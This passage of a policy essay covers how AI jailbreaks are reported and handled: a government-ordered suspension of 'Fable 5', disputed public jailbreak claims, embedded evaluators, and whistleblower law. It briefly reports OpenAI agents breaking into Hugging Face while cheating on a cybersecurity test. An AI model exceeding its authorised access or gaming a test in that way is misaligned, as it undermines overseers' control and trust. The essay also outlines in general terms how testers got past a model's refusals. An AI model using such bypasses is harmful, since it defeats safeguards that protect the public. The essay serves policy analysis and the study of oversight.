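On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and found that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that recalling every company's models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

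Anthropic published more detail when the controls ended. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that three less capable ones (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

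If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that was not already available elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but others can check it by running the same tests. The company said the jailbreak unlocked only the kind of low-risk request that its classifiers block as a precaution.

### Katie Moussouris's reading

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report.

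According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers still got help with repairs. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work rather than a bypass. She argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying to would only make the model worse at defense.

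The later repair showed that she was partly wrong. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, but it also wrongly flagged more coding requests, which is the kind of side effect she had predicted. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, since the model must locate a flaw before it can repair it. A script that tests a repair may also work as an attack on systems without the repair. So calling the work defensive is accurate but doesn't establish how dangerous it is.

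About 100 security professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar reviews and that defenders needed the best tools available. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is good evidence about how defenders use AI, but it can't confirm her description of what the researchers found.

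### What remains disputed

The biggest disagreement is over how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic and Moussouris judged it by the results in the report, which weaker models could match. The administration was also concerned about what else people might get from a model as capable as Mythos. To resolve this, independent testers could try the same technique on harder tasks, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios doesn't give the results or say whether the tests preceded the order.

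Skilled testers can find important weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said before the shutdown that no tester had found one. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's launch documents, says the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days.

The two sides also disagree about the warning Anthropic received. Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's source described a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model, as Sacks claims, because it didn't believe there was anything serious to fix, but that wouldn't settle when the government first explained its concern.

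Amazon's role is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but could not establish whether Amazon tested it for that reason. Kahn wrote on June 15 that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan later reported that Amazon had done so promptly but gave no date, so these accounts don't show how long Anthropic had to respond before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

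Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would have justified much greater urgency. Semafor could not determine what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

A US official said that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, while Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards worked well in general but failed against this technique.

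### Jailbreak claims made in public

A different jailbreak claim became public soon after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said he had obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and other subjects. He also published what he said were the model's internal instructions.

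Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers that protect against the most dangerous uses. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used such a bypass to get genuinely dangerous content.

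Readers could see Pliny's screenshots but could not tell which model had written the answers. Anthropic could check its logs, but readers had to take its word for the result. A third party with access to the screenshots and the logs could have verified the message identifiers and had experts assess the answers without publishing any more of them. It could also have examined 0DIN's claim of 11 bypasses.

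### What an agreed procedure would have changed

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, handle jailbreak reports. They would reproduce and rate each jailbreak, meet model providers every month to discuss the balance between attacks and safeguards, inform the rest of the government, and authorize a safe form of public disclosure. The table applies this process to the events of June.

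| Step | What happened | Under the CNAS process |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the government | Jassy raised the finding on an unrelated call and then told the Treasury secretary | Amazon reports it to CAISI and the NSA |
| Reproducing the attack | The government ran tests at an unstated time, and Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence | The agencies reproduce the attack and try variants before recommending a response |
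| Comparing models | Anthropic and outside experts argued that other models could do the same | The agencies test several companies' models |
| Rating severity | Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while officials called it a security threat | The agencies apply published criteria |
| Responding | The order led to a worldwide shutdown | The response might be a repair, identity checks, or a shutdown for the gravest cases |
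| Informing the public | Companies and unnamed officials gave conflicting accounts | The agencies authorize a statement that omits the method |

Testing other models would probably have made the biggest difference. If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit, the report alone was weak grounds for withdrawing Fable 5. If the agencies had found that variants of the jailbreak unlocked abilities only Mythos had, their case for a shutdown would have been much stronger, and Anthropic would have had less reason to call the jailbreak minor.

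The procedure would also need a rule for the days before the results arrive. Keeping the model online puts the public at risk if the report is serious, but suspending it lets any alarming but mistaken report shut down a product. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could immediately redirect the affected type of request to a weaker model, as Fable 5's classifiers already did for other risky requests. The agencies could order a full suspension if the developer refused, or if they had evidence that attackers were using the jailbreak. They would have to give the developer the evidence so that it knew which requests to redirect.

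Anthropic has agreed to parts of such an arrangement. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. But Anthropic will decide which jailbreaks are significant, and its promise to investigate "quickly" has no deadline. Its commitments to the government don't include warning rival developers about a jailbreak that works on their models.

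A better procedure would not have removed the distrust between Anthropic and the administration, and CNAS acknowledges that its process would only inform the government's decisions. According to Axios' US official, Lutnick told Amodei on June 12 that the goal was to take the models offline. Officials with that goal could still have imposed the controls after a reassuring test, although they would have found the decision harder to defend. The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems.

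The order may also affect who reports in the future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that it could discourage developers from being open with the government. A finder who wants a flaw fixed might also hesitate to contact an agency if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown. Publishing the possible responses in advance would reduce that fear. It would also help finders without the connections of Jassy, who reached a cabinet secretary within a day. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from xAI.

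## Hiring or contracting the finder

If Barton-Cooper had worked at xAI, he could have taken his jailbreak straight to the engineers. A developer can also let its staff test unreleased models. For these reasons, it may offer a job, a contract or a grant to an outsider who keeps sending good reports. It can also give internal access to an evaluator who works for another organization, which AI companies call embedded evaluation.

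### Who controls the work

The table compares the four arrangements. The entries for contracts and embedded evaluators are based on terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and their evaluators have described. The entries for jobs and grants are generalizations, and individual agreements differ.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who owns the result | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
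| Staff job | The developer's managers | Unreleased models, internal records and colleagues | The developer | The developer decides |
| Contract for testing time | The developer sets the scope, and the tester may choose the methods | Selected models, sometimes without safeguards | Depends on the contract | The tester, with the developer's approval |
| Grant | The researcher proposes them and the funder selects | Usually what customers get, plus credits | Usually the researcher | Usually the researcher |
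| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Part or most of what employees see | The evaluator controls its report, and the developer keeps its data | The evaluator, after the developer removes confidential details |

OpenAI has contracted outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). OpenAI says in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that it defines the scope of these campaigns, selects the testers, decides which models they can use and sets the format of their reports. It also keeps a standing list, the Red Teaming Network, of specialists in fields from healthcare and law to cybersecurity. OpenAI pays members for each project they join and doesn't require experience with AI. Members may publish their own research, but The Decoder reports that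 they must abide by non-disclosure agreements.

### Contracts for testing time

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Outside laboratories test models with their own methods, reviewers check OpenAI's methods, and specialists try a model on tasks from their own fields.

The virologist would be well suited to the specialist work. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers even harmful requests. The experts tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. A company can therefore use a contract to pay for evidence of a dangerous capability, including something like the invented pathogen conversation that OpenAI would reject under its bounties.

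OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, in money or credits, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This gives them no direct reason to exaggerate, but also less reason than bounty hunters have to keep searching once their hours are up.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published show that it keeps a lot of control. Testers may use their results for noncommercial research, but must get written approval before they publish. Anything they learn from an unreleased model is confidential. Another, looser excerpt ends most secrecy after two years and exempts academic work on publicly available versions. Two years is a long time in this industry, since OpenAI's biology bounty moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in ten months.

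OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical evaluations have appeared after such reviews. Readers can't tell whether it has refused to approve others.

### Recruiting people who break models

A contest can help a developer decide whom to hire. The four entrants who passed every level of Anthropic's public demo showed their skill more convincingly than a job application could have. Software security testers can also move into AI. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Freedom to Tinker's account of a university workshop, describes Nicholas Carlini as a research scientist at Google DeepMind who started out testing software for vulnerabilities. At the workshop he described attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data or steal parts of a commercial model. Employees can evidently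 still discuss attacks in public, at least when their employer allows it.

Developers also recruit organizations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. With OpenAI's permission, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated and published a report in August. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for further assessments.

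Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. It later agreed to embed researchers at OpenAI, although their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

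### What a salaried tester costs

Studies of software bounties have found that a program costs about as much as one or two engineers. The comparison below applies the same idea to jailbreaks. The rewards and contest hours are twice those of Anthropic's first contest, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | One salaried tester | Two contests a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay and overhead, or rewards | $400,000 (assumed) | $190,000 |
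| Staff to run the contests | None | $200,000 (assumed) |
| Total | $400,000 | $390,000 |
| Hours of testing | 1,600 (assumed) | 9,440 |
| Cost per hour | $250 | $41 |

The employee would have to achieve about six times as much per hour to match the contests, which is plausible for some work. She can use a model without safeguards, see the classifiers' scores and spend months on one difficult idea, far longer than the average contest tester. She can also check whether a fix blocks variants of the original attack. But a contest brings in many people with different ideas. A developer that wants to find rare jailbreaks should probably spend its next $400,000 on contests, and one that wants to know what an unreleased model can do should spend it on staff.

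Some bounties cost far less. The two main prizes in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) totaled $35,000, so the salary in the table would cover 11 rounds even if both prizes were won each time.

### Depth and independence

Some tests are possible only inside a developer. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Few outside organizations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. Their review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its final procedure. Embedded evaluators could go further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind a release and talk directly to employees.

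The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the drawbacks of short visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgment. A permanent team could have found the gaps earlier and read more of the transcripts itself.

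More time inside the company doesn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

The main objection to hiring is that the public loses an independent critic. If the developer employs the virologist, it decides whether anyone hears about her next jailbreak, even if it didn't hire her to silence her. At the university workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, criticized a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

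Evaluators who take no salary from a developer can still lose some independence, because needing access for their next report gives them a reason to be tactful in the current one. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report.

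### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Together that is at least $400 million a year, far more than any bounty and enough to pay for 1,000 testers at the $400,000 each assumed above. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting.

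The promise of editorial independence soon led to a dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. Anthropic said Reuters' account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

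By October 15, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic was developing:

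| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic keeps the most control over an outside assessment of one of the gravest dangers. Anthropic may have good reasons to restrict details about biological weapons, but it could redact those without a veto over the whole report. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

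A separate METR study shows both the benefits and the limits of such access. METR spent about 11 weeks analyzing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR was free to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

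METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up too. If he is right, publishing them could have increased the danger that METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how many of them were needed for safety.

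### OpenAI's pilot

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

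Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models proved much more deceptive than anything on the market, Transluce would have to leave that finding out of its public report.

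Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers cut a test short, but no record shows it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

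Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

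Employees may hesitate to accept such invitations. Weeks before the pilot, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. That seems fair. The assessors will learn things no bounty hunter could, but by Transluce's own account at least one of them lacks the access Altman promised.

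### Keeping paid testers independent

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Publication rights would help most with findings that embarrass a company but pose little danger. Some redactions are unavoidable in dangerous findings, and someone outside the company's management needs to see what the company removed. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee is independent of management but is still part of OpenAI's governance, so a government testing body would be a more independent reader.

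Evaluators can also disclose the restrictions they worked under. Transluce plans to list the access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown, but they can give less weight to a reassuring report if OpenAI refused many requests.

Outside funding would free evaluators from the fear of losing a client. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which shows that donors can fund such work on a large scale. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.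 *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

Even if evaluators were paid from a pooled fund, developers could still choose lenient ones or exclude harsh ones. To prevent this, the fund could assign evaluators itself, and developers could agree in advance to admit anyone who meets published security requirements. A developer would then have to give a reason for refusing a particular critic.

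An individual finder has less bargaining power than METR, but she can ask for some of the same protections. The virologist could accept a testing contract that keeps her method and the dangerous answers secret, provided it lets her publish the rest after an agreed period.

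## Rewarding and protecting insiders who report

If the virologist worked for the developer instead, she might learn things no outside tester could. Suppose she tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a student through work on a dangerous pathogen. Her managers leave the result out of their summary for executives and keep the release date. To report it, she has to go above them or outside the company, and she could lose her job for doing either.

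A bug bounty is unlikely to help an employee who finds a dangerous capability in internal tests. Companies usually bar their own staff from claiming bounties because they already pay staff to find flaws, and because an engineer might plant a flaw or pass one to a friend to collect the reward. A bounty report would also go to the company, which already has her finding. Her contract almost certainly forbids her to show internal test results to anyone else.

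An insider probably owns part of the company too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57%, or $245,000 to $317,000, is equity (shares or similar rights). Employees earn this equity over time (vesting) and can sell it only at certain times, so an employee may have several years' salary tied up in the company. If she holds $2 million in equity and her report lowers the company's value by 10%, she loses $200,000 even if nobody retaliates, while an outsider who reported the same danger would lose nothing.

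### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. According to the Vox passage that Willison reproduces, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which Vox said was likely worth millions of dollars. One separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity.

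Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *OpenAI Exodus* puts the amount at 85% of his family's net worth and adds that he was still under an NDA. By refusing, he kept his right to criticize the company, but he still could not reveal its secrets.

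Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In his statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision an embarrassment and said he should have known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though the signature doesn't prove he had noticed the clause. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the promise of silence. This let Kokotajlo keep his equity.

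In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

In July, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get permission before approaching regulators and to give up any whistleblower award. An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency, even if no employee stays silent as a result. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy.

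Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found few specific protections in that policy. It also criticized OpenAI for sending reports through its legal team, which would have to defend the company in any dispute that followed. OpenAI's changes were substantial, but they came after press coverage and depended on the company's own promises. Kokotajlo had little legal protection when he made his choice.

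### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some insiders who report. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of these companies may report a violation of the law, including SB 53. Only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone.

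The virologist would very likely qualify, because her job is to test for biological risk. An accountant who happened to see the same result might not. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them late in the process, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers often use contractors for red teaming, so this excludes some of the people most likely to find a dangerous capability.

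The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The pathogen finding could qualify, provided the information wasn't already public. A jailbreak that helped a human hacker shut down hospitals would not qualify, however many people died, because a human directed the attack.

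The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets covered employees report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a covered colleague who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who reported, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not see it. This channel could get the virologist's finding past her managers to the executives they had misled.

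An insider can submit a report through the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real. If the company discovers her identity and fires her over an honest but weakly supported report, she may have no claim.

If she does qualify, she only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can stop the dismissal while the case continues and make the company pay her lawyers. But the law offers no reward, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, less than a week of the median Anthropic engineer's pay.

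Her report may also achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the law leaves employees with the greater moral responsibility for saying what the risks are. The virologist should therefore look for a violation in the same events. If the company published a materially misleading account of its biological testing, she could report that, and the state could seek a penalty.

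### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover contractors and former employees nationwide. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, their supervisors or colleagues with authority to act. An NDA could not take these rights away.

The bill covers violations of federal law during the development or use of AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system. A jailbreak doesn't fit the definition of a security lapse, because it gives the user answers and not the model itself. Someone who reported a jailbreak would have to rely on a clause about failing "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

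Gitau and colleagues want Congress to drop the bill's words about an appropriate response. Under that wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defense. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators. It protects people only from an employer that pays them, so it would not protect METR's staff from a developer that gives METR access but no fee. This gap matters more now that evaluators work inside the companies.

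An employee who won her case would get her job back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs. For a median Anthropic engineer who lost a year's work, double back pay would be $480,000 to $624,000 if a court counted only cash pay, or about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Courts have disagreed about whether unvested equity counts, so Gitau and colleagues recommend naming it in the bill. They also recommend protecting employees on work visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs.

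The bill has broad support but has not become law. It has sponsors from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote the bill, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending on November 5. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

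Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would replace state safety laws with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A revised version would override only the less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft by Anthropic that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. If Congress removed SB 53's duties, employees could no longer report violations of them, even if the ban on retaliation survived.

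### Protection in Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers an important omission because in many San Francisco area couples, both partners work in AI.

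The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an insider could report a developer that failed to do this before anyone was hurt. The insider could report to the company or directly to the authorities. The EU's AI Office has a dedicated reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialize in AI.

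Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects some public disclosures. An insider may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A release planned for next week might justify going public, but one planned for next year probably would not. The directive offers no reward. A researcher in San Francisco could send information to the AI Office, but European law might do little to stop her American employer from firing her.

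| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees with responsibility for serious risks; other employees for violations only | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Managers, California's attorney general, federal authorities | None |
| Federal bill, not enacted | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, poor responses to specific dangers, risks of theft | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | None |
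| EU directive and AI Act | Most people with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office and sometimes the public | None |
| SEC program | Individuals with original information | Violations of securities law | The SEC | 10% to 30% of money collected, above a threshold |

### Departures and dismissals in 2026

Several insiders spoke out in 2026, mostly by resigning. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned in his resignation letter, "The world is in peril." Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma also wrote that it was hard to make sure an organization's principles really guided its actions. He was the first author of the paper on Anthropic's first jailbreak contest.

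Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more political effect. One of his reasons was that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that his statement increased alarm while senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to take reasonable precautions. This requirement would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who saw her company neglect it could report a violation of federal law without having to prove a catastrophic risk.

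In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for a change in the industry's safety culture. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". Wiblin argues that public objections work because companies fear losing talented staff. That is plausible, and Coxon's case suggests that public objections can also influence politicians. But general warnings don't give a regulator a specific test result to check, and people who resign won't see later results.

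Employees who stay can also lose their jobs. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise. Even that rule might not have helped her, because concerns about a lawful product don't necessarily count as protected.

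The three OpenAI employees who lost their jobs that autumn were safety researchers. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Nobody has said publicly what the information was. If it concerned a catastrophic risk, SB 53 could have protected them for sending it to the attorney general, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators as recipients.

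### What a share of the penalty would buy

The SEC pays insiders as well as protecting them. If someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Tipsters can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The largest award so far, in 2023, was about $279 million.

Research on fraud suggests that paying insiders to report works. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare workers can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of what it recovers. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower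 Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) studied suits under the same act and found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits and a higher share of settlements. If the money had mainly attracted worthless claims, the share of settlements should have fallen.

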